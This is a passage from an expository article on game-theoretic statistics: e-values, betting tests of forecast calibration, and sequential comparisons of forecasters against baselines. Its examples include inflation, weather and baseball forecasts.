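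With e-values the average stays at or below 1. The analyst looks at the e-value, e, and announces the level 1/e or any less demanding level. A false claim then counts for at most e, which has an expectation of at most 1. The same holds for the current value of an e-process, so the analyst can choose both the stopping time and the level after seeing the results. But its peak value supports a claim only at a level fixed in advance, unless the analyst first applies an adjuster.

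This guarantee limits the average, over all outcomes, of the ratio between the actual error rate at the announced level and the level itself. It does not ensure that, when the null hypothesis is true, at most 1% of claims announced at the 1% level are false alarms. For example, an all-or-nothing bet that pays 100 with probability 1% produces an announcement at the 1% level only when it wins, so if the null hypothesis is true, every announcement at that level is a false alarm.

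Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, gives a formal argument for controlling that ratio, which Vovk proposed in 1993 and which had previously been defended only informally. Some recent authors prefer a different criterion, under which the overall chance of a false claim must not exceed the average announced level. Koning proves that only the ratio satisfies three conditions. First, validity must depend only on how often the analyst makes each possible announcement. Second, it must agree with the classical definition when the level is fixed. Third, choosing a level by a method unrelated to the data, such as tossing a coin, must not make a set of valid tests invalid or a set of invalid tests valid.

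P-values fail a similar condition. Koning describes two invalid p-values, one of which falls to 0.01 or below 2% of the time under the null hypothesis, while the other falls to 0.05 or below 8% of the time. An analyst who tosses a fair coin to decide which one to report has a valid p-value. Choosing at random between two invalid e-values can never produce a valid one, because each has an expectation above 1 and so does the random choice. This difference may not matter to someone who cares only about the error rate of the whole procedure, but a reader who learns how the coin fell has a p-value that was invalid on its own.

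## Can a forecaster earn trust by passing a running test of calibration?

In the games so far, the bettor usually backed the forecaster, and a large capital was evidence of skill. In a test of calibration, the bettor bets against the forecaster, as Shafer's sceptic did against the weather forecaster. The null hypothesis is that the forecaster's own probabilities are right, and a sceptic who gets rich has discredited them. A sceptic's failure to get rich, even after years of betting, does not show that the forecaster can be trusted.

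### Betting at the forecaster's own odds

A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the event happens, and to sell the opposite ticket for 10 cents. A sceptic may buy either. In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, Shafer (2023) measures the evidence against the forecaster by dividing the sceptic's final capital by the starting capital.

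Suppose the forecaster states a probability p and the sceptic believes the probability is q. The sceptic can place a *likelihood-ratio bet*, which multiplies the capital by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. If the forecaster is right, the expected factor is

$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1,$$

so the bet is fair, and the sceptic's capital is an e-process.

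For example, a forecaster states 90% for each of 20 events, and the sceptic suspects that the true figure is 70%. Each event that happens multiplies the sceptic's capital by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If only 14 of the 20 happen, the sceptic finishes with (0.7/0.9)¹⁴ × 3⁶, or about 21.6, enough to reject the forecaster's probabilities at the 5% level. If 18 happen, as the forecaster predicted, the sceptic finishes with about 0.10.

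As before, the sceptic can change the bet from one forecast to the next. Shafer even allows the forecaster and the sceptic to be the same person. But someone who runs several sceptics against one forecaster has to report their combined result, losses included, as with the 20 chemicals.

### Judging only the forecasts and the outcomes

The sceptic needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes to settle these bets, whether the forecaster ran a computer model, switched methods halfway or followed a hunch. In the 1980s, the statistician A. Philip Dawid turned this into the *prequential principle* (the word refers to predictions made in sequence), which requires a test of a forecaster to use only the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed.

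*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) repeats Dawid's example of a Chicago weather forecaster who made 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts of rain between 1972 and 1976. Even someone who knows no meteorology can group the forecasts by stated probability, plot how often it rained in each group, and see that the forecaster was well calibrated.

The principle avoids a difficulty like the one with the funder's unused offer. A conventional test of a whole record needs a probability for every way the record could have gone, including what the forecaster would have said after outcomes that never occurred. A human forecaster has no such list. Shafer reports that some statisticians found Dawid's proposal confusing because it left so much unspecified that they couldn't tell what was being tested. The betting game tests the forecasts themselves, one at a time.

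The sceptic can also test the forecaster just as well without knowing the forecasting method, at least for yes-or-no outcomes. Vovk (2009) proves this in *Prequential probability* for every suspicious pattern of practical interest, such as a large gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event. If no forecasting method implies more than a 1% chance that its own record will show the pattern, the sceptic can bet so that the capital multiplies about a hundredfold whenever the pattern appears.

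In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid called the principle "rather vague" and more of a meta-principle. He added that nobody can avoid following it in betting games, because there are only forecasts and outcomes to compare.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Central banks and weather services often forecast a quantity, such as next month's inflation, by giving a whole probability distribution. The usual tool for checking such forecasts is the *probability integral transform*, or PIT, the probability the forecast gave to a result at or below the one that occurred. If a bank forecasts inflation with a bell curve centred on 2% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and inflation turns out to be 2.5%, the PIT is 0.84.

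When forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them fall below 0.1 and about a tenth above 0.9. If too many are near 0 and 1, the forecast distributions were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. If too many are near the middle, the distributions were too wide. If too many are toward one end, the forecasts were biased.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel built a betting test on this idea in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). Before each outcome, the sceptic draws a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 with a total area of 1. The height of the curve at the PIT value is the factor that multiplies the capital. If the values are evenly spread, the average height is 1 and the bet is fair. A sceptic who suspects overconfidence draws a U shape, such as

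$$f(z) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{z(1-z)}},$$

which multiplies the capital by 3.2 at a PIT of 0.99 and by 0.64 at a PIT of 0.5.

The sceptic can also learn the shape from the record. In the main version of the test, the sceptic fits a curve from the beta family, which includes slopes, humps and U shapes, to all earlier PIT values and bets on that curve next time. The sceptic uses the first ten forecasts only for learning. In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues compared this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-length test of whether values are evenly spread. When the sceptic could stop on reaching the threshold, the betting test was better at detecting distributions of the wrong width and worse at detecting bias. The betting tests detected fewer errors than the standard ones when the capital was read only at the end.

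The advantage of a running test is clearest when a forecaster's errors change direction. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance every day, and it rains on 70 of the first 100 days and on 30 of the next 100. It rained on exactly half of the 200 days, so comparing the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain shows no error. A sceptic who bets 40% of their current capital on rain each day, at even odds, has multiplied the starting capital by about 3,700 after 100 days. By day 200, the same betting strategy has lost nearly all of it.

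This happened with real forecasts for Schwerin, one of 22 German weather stations studied in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. A sceptic betting against the 24-hour wind forecasts had more than 10 million by the end of 2011 but almost nothing when the record ended in March 2014. The PIT values look nearly even over the whole period because the forecasts were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other afterwards. By Ville's inequality, the peak still justifies rejecting calibration at a level fixed in advance.

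Changes in the sceptic's capital over time can also help to locate a fault in the forecasts. On the island of Helgoland, the sceptic usually made money from the temperature forecasts between January and June but not in the second half of the year. The forecasters had corrected for the seasons, but they had split the year at April and October.

### Inflation in three economies

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, ran the same kind of test on monthly inflation forecasts. They re-created what nine models would have predicted 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Each forecast used only data for the period up to its date, but the data were later revised versions. There are 470 forecasts for the United States (from 1986), 305 for Switzerland (from 2000) and 175 for the euro area (from late 2010), all ending in April 2025.

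Four of the models are simple. The Gaussian no-change forecast centres a bell curve on the latest inflation figure, and the rolling mean centres one on the average of the last 20 months. The probabilistic no-change forecast treats the last 20 figures as equally likely outcomes. ARIMA(1,1,0) predicts the next change in inflation from the previous one. The rest also use about 20 economic series. Three are Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict every series from the recent past of all of them and differ in their starting assumptions. A dynamic factor model condenses the series into a few common trends, and a distributional random forest combines many decision trees.

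For forecasts one month ahead, a capital of 100 rejects calibration at the 1% level. The table shows the sceptic's peak capital and, in brackets, the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the full record. That test was not applied to the probabilistic no-change forecast.

| Model, one month ahead | United States | Euro area | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian no-change | 1,870 (0.16) | 1,210 (0.66) | 2.1 (0.20) |
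| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 18,200 (0.26) | 200 (0.52) | 1.4 (0.11) |
| Dynamic factor model | 97,000 (0.10) | 1.9 × 10⁷ (0.82) | 1.4 (0.06) |
| Vector autoregression (Normal–Wishart version) | 5.7 × 10³⁰ (0.31) | 5.1 × 10²⁹ (0.16) | 20,000 (0.97) |
| Random forest | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ (below 0.001) | 113 (0.004) | 1.2 × 10⁷ (below 0.001) |
| Rolling mean | 2.3 × 10³⁴ (below 0.001) | 3.4 × 10⁷ (0.15) | 3.3 × 10⁹ (0.02) |
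| Probabilistic no-change | 57 | 1.0 | 2.4 × 10⁷ |

With all three vector autoregressions included, the sceptic rejected 22 of the 27 one-month records. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected 4 of 24 at the same level.

The sceptic's gains came at different times for different models. The vector autoregressions were overconfident, and the sceptic gained most against them during the financial crisis of 2008–2009 in the United States and during the inflation surge of 2021–2022 in the euro area. Evidence against the American no-change and ARIMA forecasts built up mainly in the 1990s. The sceptic gained almost nothing against the euro-area dynamic factor model until late 2022, when the model's distributions became too narrow and the sceptic's capital began to climb to 19 million.

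The American dynamic factor model's distributions were too wide in the 1990s, and the sceptic profited by betting on that. In the early 2000s they were too narrow, but the sceptic was still betting that they were too wide, so it lost capital even though the forecasts remained miscalibrated. These opposite errors cancel over the full record, so the PIT values look roughly even, with a p-value of 0.097 in the paper's table (its text has 0.97, apparently a misprint).

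At longer horizons, successive forecasts overlap, so the test needs a higher threshold and errors are harder to detect. The vector autoregressions still failed at every horizon in the United States, and they failed by very large margins at three months and beyond in the euro area. In Switzerland, the sceptic made no more than about 5 from the Gaussian no-change, ARIMA or dynamic factor forecasts at any horizon.

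Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models were often "surprisingly well calibrated". This fairly describes the Swiss results and the contrast with the vector autoregressions, but at one month the Gaussian no-change and ARIMA forecasts also crossed the threshold in the other two economies. With 27 tests at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false rejection could be as high as 27%, so the marginal rejections, at 113 and 200, should be read with caution. Values like 10³⁰ are too large for this to be a concern. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also less sensitive to distributions of the wrong width, so continuous monitoring doesn't explain the whole gap between the tests.

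### Why a poor sceptic proves little

In the euro area, 46% of the inflation figures fell at the extremes of the probabilistic no-change forecast's 20 values, where a calibrated forecast would have put about 10%. The forecast was badly wrong, but the sceptic failed to profit from it, so the result, a peak of 1.0, looks like a perfect pass.

A sceptic can fail to make much money for many reasons that do the forecaster no credit, such as betting too timidly. A sceptic who always stakes 0 will never discredit any forecaster. In the example where 14 of 20 events happened at a stated 90%, a sceptic who bet on 70% finished with 21.6, but one who bet on 89% would have finished with only 1.5.

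A forecaster can also pass because their record is short. If events given 90% really happen 85% of the time, even a sceptic who knows the true figure and bets against the forecasts needs about 245 of them, on average, to multiply the starting stake by 20. Most public forecasters don't have a record that long on comparable questions.

The sceptic may also lack the relevant information. Suppose a retailer forecasts a level that sales should stay below on 70% of days. Sales stay below it on 90% of ordinary days but only 50% of promotion days, and half the days have promotions. The forecast is therefore right overall, and a sceptic who can't tell which days have promotions has no profitable bet. A sceptic with the promotion calendar could multiply their starting money by 20 in about 30 days. In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in sales forecasts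 that Chronos-2, a widely used forecasting model, made for the Rossmann chain of shops. For levels near the middle of the distribution, sceptics who used only the past record of hits and misses rarely rejected the forecasts, but those who also knew about promotions and Saturdays found clear errors.

Forecasts can all be wrong and still produce perfectly uniform PIT values. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who takes the correct distribution each day and mixes it with a copy shifted up or down by one unit, depending on a coin toss. Every forecast is distorted, but the upward and downward shifts balance exactly, so nobody can win by betting on the PIT values alone.

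Finally, the forecasts may be too vague to be useful. In a town where it rains unpredictably on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated but tells people nothing about tomorrow that they couldn't learn from the town's records. Forecasters can also achieve calibration without knowledge in more elaborate ways.

A small e-value can sometimes support the hypothesis under test. Chugg and colleagues require that the inverse of the e-value also be an e-value when the two hypotheses are swapped, and that the rival hypothesis be a serious claim about the world. A likelihood ratio between two definite hypotheses meets the first condition. When 18 of the 20 events happened, the sceptic who had bet on 70% finished with an e-value of 0.098. The inverse, 10.2, is evidence against the claim that the true chance was 70%, and so it favours the forecaster over that one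 rival. It does not rule out other rivals, since the same record gives an e-value of only 1.2 against a figure of 85%.

The Schwerin sceptic's near-zero final capital does not meet the second condition. The sceptic bet on a curve that changed every day with the data, and nobody believes that this sequence of curves describes how the weather deviates from the forecasts. The sceptic's losses therefore do not support the forecasts, which were biased to the end.

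### Putting the burden on the forecaster

The remedy is to test the null hypothesis that the forecasts are miscalibrated by more than a stated tolerance, instead of the null that they are calibrated. The forecaster then earns support only if the test rejects the null, so a short record or overly cautious betting rightly provides none.

Take again a forecaster who keeps stating 90%. With a tolerance of five points for overconfidence, the null hypothesis is that the true chance is at most 85% every time. The bettor now backs the forecaster, multiplying the capital by 0.9/0.85 when the event happens and by 0.1/0.15 when it does not. The bet is fair at 85% and unfavourable at anything lower. The choice of tolerance largely determines how long the record must be:

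| Null hypothesis: the true chance is at most | Capital after 18 of 20 | Forecasts needed to reach 20 if the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10.2 | about 26 |
| 80% | 2.1 | about 82 |
| 85% | 1.2 | about 275 |
| 88% | 1.04 | about 1,500 |

To guard against underconfidence as well, the analyst plays a second game against "the true chance is at least 95%" and reports the lower of the two capitals. The forecasts can still be wrong even if the analyst wins both games. If the events happened 80% of the time in one year and always in the next, the average would be 90%, and the analyst would eventually win both games even though the forecasts were ten points off throughout. Anyone who suspects such a change should test the periods separately and announce that plan before the outcomes arrive.

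A tolerance helps in this way only if the null hypothesis is that the forecaster is miscalibrated. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes tolerances of 0.01 to 0.05 as typical, but its null hypothesis is that the forecaster is calibrated to within the tolerance, so the forecaster passes unless there is strong evidence of greater miscalibration. With a five-point tolerance and 20 forecasts of 90%, such a test at the 5% level rejects only if 13 or fewer of the events happen. If each event actually had a 70% chance, the forecaster would still pass 61% of the time. The tolerance makes the check more lenient, and a short record makes it more lenient still, which is the opposite of what is needed for a system on which lives may depend.

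Statisticians already have a reversed test for records of fixed length. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, compute a band that contains the whole curve relating stated probabilities to true frequencies, with a chosen level of confidence. They assume only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. If the band lies close enough to the line of perfect calibration, the analyst can reject the hypothesis of serious miscalibration. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes a similar "opposite" test for forecasts of averages. The betting version gives the same kind of positive conclusion while the record is still growing.

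A tolerance does not rule out vague forecasts, however. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day can, given enough days, build a record that rejects the null hypothesis of miscalibration while knowing only the historical average. To earn trust as a source of information, a forecaster needs a record that rejects the null hypothesis of being no better than a baseline that always forecasts that average. The game against coin flips was the simplest case of this test. When the forecast probabilities vary, the test has to compare the forecaster's scores with the baseline's.

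## How can a growing record show that a forecaster beats a baseline?

A forecaster's advantage on one event is the *score difference*, the baseline's Brier score minus the forecaster's. It is positive when the forecaster did better. A few score differences are weak evidence of who forecasts better. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) compare forecasts for the seven baseball games of the 2019 World Series. FiveThirtyEight had an average Brier score of 0.302, and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.295. An imaginary Washington Nationals fan who gave the team at least a 60% chance in every game did better, at 0.274, and forecasting 50% every time did better still, at 0.25. But over ten years of games, the bookmakers beat FiveThirtyEight, and FiveThirtyEight beat the 50% rule.

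### A bet on the score difference

Suppose the baseline gives an event the probability b, the forecaster gives it f, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score difference is

$$(b-y)^2-(f-y)^2 = 2(f-b)(y-m),\qquad m=\frac{b+f}{2}.$$

If the true probability is π, the expected difference is 2(f − b)(π − m). A forecaster whose f is above b therefore has the advantage exactly when π is above the midpoint m, where f is closer to π than b is. For a baseline of 50% and a forecast of 80%, the midpoint is 65%, so the null hypothesis that the baseline is at least as good means that the true probability is at most 65%.

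Henzi and Ziegel turn the score difference into a bet on the forecaster:

$$E = 1+\lambda\,\frac{\text{score difference}}{\text{the most the forecaster can lose by}},$$

where the stake λ is above 0 and at most 1. In the example, the score difference is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 if the event happens and 0.25 − 0.64 = −0.39 if it does not. The capital grows by a factor of 1 + 0.54λ in the first case and shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ in the second. At a true probability of 65% the expected factor is exactly 1, and at any lower probability it is below 1, so E is an e-value. Dividing by 0.39 ensures that the bettor can never lose more than the stake. Henzi and Ziegel prove that any e-value for a single forecast must have this form if it is to favour the bettor whenever the forecaster really is better.

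To choose the stake, the bettor needs a guess q at the true probability. The stake with the highest growth rate under that guess multiplies the capital by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it does not. A bettor who accepts the forecaster's 80% stakes 0.43 of the capital, and the capital is multiplied by 0.8/0.65, or 1.23, if the event happens and by 0.2/0.35, or 0.57, if it does not.

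That bet is rather large. If the event happens 70% of the time, the forecaster is closer to the truth than the baseline, but the bettor slowly loses money. The bet makes money in the long run only if the true probability is above 73%. Henzi and Ziegel suggest guessing a true probability halfway between the midpoint and the forecast, which is 72.5% here. The table shows both bets for a baseline of 50%.

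| Forecast | Midpoint | Face-value bet: event happens / does not | Halfway bet: event happens / does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72.5% | 1.31 / 0.18 | 1.16 / 0.59 |
| 80% | 65% | 1.23 / 0.57 | 1.12 / 0.79 |
| 60% | 55% | 1.09 / 0.89 | 1.05 / 0.94 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.75 / 1.17 | 0.88 / 1.08 |

If events given 80% happen 80% of the time, the face-value bettor needs about 55 forecasts to reach a capital of 20, and the halfway bettor needs about 77. If they happen 70% of the time, the halfway bettor still reaches 20, but after about 730 forecasts. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, bettors using the halfway guess detected real advantages almost as often as a bettor who knew the true probabilities, while those using the face-value guess did clearly worse. A t-test performed only once detected real advantages more often than any of the e-values.

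The choice of scoring rule matters little in this example. With the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the break-even point moves from 65% to 66%. Requiring the baseline to be at least as good under *every* proper scoring rule makes a bigger difference. The null hypothesis then allows true probabilities only up to 50%, so the bet becomes the sceptic's bet against the baseline's calibration, with factors of 1.6 and 0.4. Rejecting this null hypothesis shows that the baseline was too low, but not whether the forecaster's 80% was closer.

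### Better sometimes or better on average

The factors multiply into a running capital. As before, each factor must be fair given the past, and this determines which hypothesis the capital can test. Let $\delta_t$ be the expected score difference on forecast t, given everything known before the outcome. The capital is an e-process for the *strong null*, under which $\delta_t \le 0$ for every t. The *weak null* requires only that the average of $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_t$ be at most 0 at every time t. The strong null implies the weak null, but the converse fails because the baseline can be better on average without being better every time.

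Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance every day that a certain train will be late, and the baseline forecast is 50%. The record starts on a Monday and runs for ten weeks. Engineering works delay the train every Sunday, and on other days it is late half the time.

| | Days | Late | Forecaster's average Brier score | Baseline's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundays | 10 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
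| Other days | 60 | 30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| All days | 70 | 40 | 0.297 | 0.25 |

A bettor who knows about the engineering works can bet only on Sundays, as if the true chance were 90%. After ten Sundays the bettor's capital is (0.9/0.65)¹⁰, or about 26, which is enough to reject the strong null at the 5% level. The rejection is correct, since the forecaster is better on Sundays. But a passenger who relied on this forecaster all week would have done worse than one who assumed 50%, and a bettor who made the face-value bet every day would have finished with a capital of 0.0002.

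Choe and Ramdas give a more extreme version, in which the forecaster gains 0.1 every Sunday and loses 1 on each of the other six days. Any powerful test of the strong null will eventually reject it, and a reader could easily take the rejection to mean that the worse forecaster is better overall.

### A running interval for the advantage

Choe and Ramdas estimate the average advantage directly. Their method produces a confidence sequence, a new interval after each outcome, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the average advantage up to its own date. If $\hat\delta_i$ is the observed score difference on forecast i and $\hat\Delta_t$ is the average of the first t of them, the interval is

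$$\hat\Delta_t \pm \frac{u(\hat V_t)}{t},\qquad \hat V_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(\hat\delta_i-\hat\Delta_{i-1}\bigr)^2.$$

$\hat V_t$ adds up how far each score difference fell from the average of the earlier ones. The function u, which the analyst chooses in advance, grows slightly faster than a square root, so the interval narrows as the record grows. It narrows faster when the difference between the two forecasters' scores is steady. Statisticians call this an *empirical-Bernstein* interval because its width depends on the variability observed in the data rather than on the worst case.

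The matching e-process for the weak null is

$$E_t=\exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t}\hat\delta_i-\psi(\lambda)\,\hat V_t\Bigr),\qquad \psi(\lambda)=\frac{-\log(1-c\lambda)-c\lambda}{c^2},$$

where c is twice the largest possible size of a score difference and λ is at least 0 and below 1/c. The first term rewards the forecaster's total advantage, and the second makes a deduction for its variability. To see why this works, replace each observed difference in the formula by its excess over the expected difference $\delta_i$. Choe and Ramdas prove that the result is the capital in a game that never favours the bettor, whatever the truth. Under the weak null, the expected differences never add up to more than 0, so $E_t$ can never exceed that capital.

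The analyst either fixes λ for the whole record or divides the starting capital among many values of λ. Either way, the analyst can't raise the stake for Sundays, so good and bad days count equally. In the train example, the score differences add up to −3.3, and this e-process finishes below 1 for every positive λ.

Testing the weak null takes longer than testing the strong null. Suppose again that events given 80% happen 80% of the time and the baseline is 50%. With c = 2, which allows for any pair of Brier forecasts, reaching 20 takes about 120 forecasts even with the best λ, compared with 55 for the face-value bet against the strong null. A tighter bound on the score differences would reduce the number of forecasts needed.

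The method requires few assumptions. The forecasts must precede the outcomes, and the score differences must have a known limit, as they do for the Brier score. The outcomes may depend on each other, the true probabilities may change abruptly, and the forecasters may switch methods or copy each other. By contrast, the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists have used since 1995 to compare average scores, relies on a large-sample approximation and assumes that the score differences behave the same way throughout the record. The logarithmic score has no limit, because a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. Choe and Ramdas therefore use a rescaled version with a limit on one side, which gives a bound in only one direction.

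One simulation tested the intervals on 10,000 events whose true probability jumped several times. One forecaster stated about 80% for the first 6,000 events and about 20% afterwards, and a rival did the opposite. The e-process measuring evidence for the rival stayed below 1 for the first 2,000 events, grew large until event 6,000 and then fell back below 1, in line with the true average. The intervals contained the true average at every point in every repetition. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, recalculated after each event, missed it at some point in far more than 5% of repetitions, and the miss rate kept climbing. The new intervals' miss rate of zero means they are wider than they need to be.

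### Ten years of baseball

Choe and Ramdas then applied the method to all 25,165 Major League games from 2010 to 2019, including the play-offs. They converted the bookmakers' closing odds into probabilities and compared four other forecasters with these probabilities. One of the four used each team's winning record. Another, K29, is an algorithm designed to produce calibrated forecasts from past results.

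| Forecaster | Average advantage over the bookmakers | 95% interval | E-value for the bookmakers being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | −0.0016 | −0.00265 to −0.00062 | 2,979 |
| Winning record | −0.0079 | −0.0098 to −0.0060 | above 10,000 |
| Always 50% | −0.0091 | −0.0112 to −0.0071 | above 10,000 |
| K29 | −0.0115 | −0.0139 to −0.0091 | above 10,000 |

The interval for FiveThirtyEight included zero for most of the first four seasons' worth of games. It lay below zero after about 10,000 games, so it took nearly half the decade to distinguish FiveThirtyEight from the bookmakers. The rescaled logarithmic score gave the same ranking of the two.

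The interval shows that FiveThirtyEight did only slightly worse than the bookmakers, even though the e-value of 2,979 is strong evidence of a difference. A Brier difference of 0.0016 is what would separate a forecaster who missed the true probability by four percentage points in every game from one who always gave the true probability. FiveThirtyEight's advantage over a forecaster who always says 50% was about four-fifths as large as the bookmakers'. The comparison may also slightly favour the bookmakers, because closing odds can reflect news that arrives just before a game. Although K29 aims for calibration, its average Brier score was worse than that of always saying 50%.

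### Rain at four airports

Both pairs of researchers studied the same rain forecasts, so we can see how much the choice of null matters. Weather services run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and statisticians turn the spread of predictions into a probability of rain. Henzi and Ziegel compared three ways of doing this, using data from 2007 to 2017 for Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich airports. They fitted each method on half the data and tested it on the rest, between 1,128 and 1,809 days per airport.

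Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) assumes little except that rain becomes more likely as the model predicts more of it. Heteroscedastic censored logistic regression (HCLR) assumes a particular formula and also uses the spread among the model runs. The third method is a simplified HCLR that ignores the spread. The table covers one-day-ahead forecasts. Its last column shows whether Choe and Ramdas's 90% confidence sequence established an average advantage for the first method in each pair.

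| Comparison | Airport | Average Brier scores | E-value against the strong null | Diebold–Mariano p-value | Average advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDR and simplified HCLR | Brussels | 0.107, 0.118 | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.00001 | yes |
| | Frankfurt | 0.109, 0.114 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.02 | no |
| | London | 0.135, 0.139 | 15 | 0.13 | no |
| | Zurich | 0.104, 0.110 | 30,000 | 0.006 | no |
| HCLR and simplified HCLR | Brussels | 0.117, 0.118 | 130 | 0.07 | no |
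| | Frankfurt | 0.111, 0.114 | 2,400 | 0.000003 | yes |
| | London | 0.138, 0.139 | 2.8 | 0.37 | no |
| | Zurich | 0.108, 0.110 | 62 | 0.0003 | yes |

The largest e-value in the table is 160 billion, for IDR at Frankfurt, yet the confidence sequence could not establish an average advantage in that comparison. At Zurich, it established an advantage in a comparison with an e-value of 62 but not in one with an e-value of 30,000. This is probably because HCLR and its simplified version give very similar forecasts, so their score differences vary little from day to day and a small average advantage is easier to detect. IDR has a larger average advantage, but its score differences vary more.

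Henzi and Ziegel at first found the Brussels comparison between HCLR and its simplified version puzzling, because the e-value is decisive by the usual scale but the p-value is not significant. They attribute the disagreement to the different null hypotheses. The average scores differ by only 0.001, which is weak evidence about the average, but the strong null requires the simplified version to be at least as good every day, and small pieces of evidence against this can accumulate over years.

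A confidence sequence that has excluded zero can also include it again as the record grows. At Brussels, Choe and Ramdas found IDR better than simplified HCLR as early as 2012. The interval included zero again from late 2012 to late 2015, but from 2016 it excluded zero in IDR's favour.

When forecasts are for several days ahead, the next bet must be placed before the last one is settled. For a five-day forecast, Henzi and Ziegel run five separate games, each betting on every fifth day, and average the five capitals. Each game uses only a fifth of the data, and the average of the capitals grows far more slowly than their product would. At Brussels, HCLR beat IDR five days ahead with a score of 0.161 against 0.171, about the same margin as in the top row of the table. The p-value was 0.0002, but the e-value was only 17. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a powerful e-process and a confidence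 sequence for the average advantage of such forecasts as an open problem.

Henzi and Ziegel also tested warnings of heavy rain, defined as an amount that occurred on only one day in ten in the earlier data. They counted only days on which at least one method gave heavy rain a 50% chance or more. Forecasters know which days qualify before the outcome, so selecting those days does not bias the test. This left 72 to 116 one-day forecasts per airport. The e-value for using the spread among the model runs was 3,703 at Brussels but below 1 at the other three airports, and they found the overall evidence unexpectedly weak.

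### Choosing between two rivals

Often neither forecaster is an obvious baseline, and someone simply wants to know which one to use. Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, adapt Wald's sequential test to this problem. They track

$$C_n=\exp\Bigl(\omega\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\delta_i\Bigr)$$

and choose one method if it rises above an upper boundary, the other if it falls below a lower boundary, and otherwise wait for more data. The *learning rate* ω controls how strongly each score difference counts.

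This is the e-process for the weak null without the deduction for variability, and leaving that out can produce false evidence that one forecaster is better. If the true probability is 65%, forecasts of 50% and 80% have the same expected Brier score. With ω = 1, the expected factor per forecast is 0.65e^0.21 + 0.35e^−0.39, or about 1.04, and the running total would pass 20 within 100 forecasts about a quarter of the time.

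Frazier and Poskitt exclude such cases by testing a slightly stronger null hypothesis, in which the expected factor at ω = 1 is at most 1 every time. In their broader result, the error guarantee holds only if ω stays below a limit that depends on the unknown truth. They recommend trying several values of ω on past data, checking that the results look similar, and averaging the statistics for ω = ¼, ½ and 1. This check is sensible, but it does not prove that all three values are below the limit. Their statement that the method needs no assumptions about the forecasts is therefore too strong.

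The method did well in their simulations, which used 1,000 artificial series for each setting. One setting compared a random-walk model with a model in which the series tends to return to its average. When the series did return to its average, the sequential test selected the better model on squared error in 95% of runs with 100 observations, while the Diebold–Mariano test did so in 81% with 500. When the random walk was correct, both tests selected the wrong model in 1% of runs or fewer. In another setting, with two models designed to forecast almost equally well, the Diebold–Mariano test selected the alternative in 20% of runs on the logarithmic score and the sequential test in 0.1%. For combinations of forecasts, the two tests had nearly the same power, 47% and 46%.

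### Matching the test to the claim

Rejecting the strong null supports the modest claim that the forecaster sometimes has information the baseline lacks, which can be useful to establish. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test for comparing a new method with an established one, since a new method should beat the old one at least some of the time. Choe and Ramdas add the case of two models by the same analyst, one of which uses more information. The strong null is plausible in that case because the extra information might be useless. Hardly anyone would expect one of two unrelated forecasters to be better every time, so rejecting the strong null for them tells us little.

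Someone deciding whether to rely on a forecaster for every question needs evidence against the weak null. If the forecaster claims skill on only one kind of question, such as those about Sunday trains, the analyst can announce that restriction in advance and test the average over only those questions.

Rejecting the weak null does not show how large the advantage is. E-values grow with the length of the record, so a tiny advantage over 25,000 forecasts can produce a larger e-value than a big advantage over 50. An interval for the advantage shows its size separately from the length of the record. It also shows whether a failure to reject comes from a close contest or a short record. Intervals from −0.001 to 0.001 and from −0.1 to 0.1 both include zero, but the first indicates a close contest and the second a short record. A reader who would pay for forecasts only if they improved the Brier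 score by 0.01 can check whether the whole interval lies above 0.01. The same 95% guarantee also covers another reader who uses a different threshold on a different day.

The average advantage can change as the record grows, so a later interval may fall entirely outside an earlier one without contradicting it. For the same reason, an analyst should not narrow the latest interval by keeping only the part that overlaps with earlier ones. Choe and Ramdas stress that these conclusions concern forecasts already made. To predict that the advantage will last, a reader has to assume that the forecasters and the world will keep behaving as they have, which the method does not assume.

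## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

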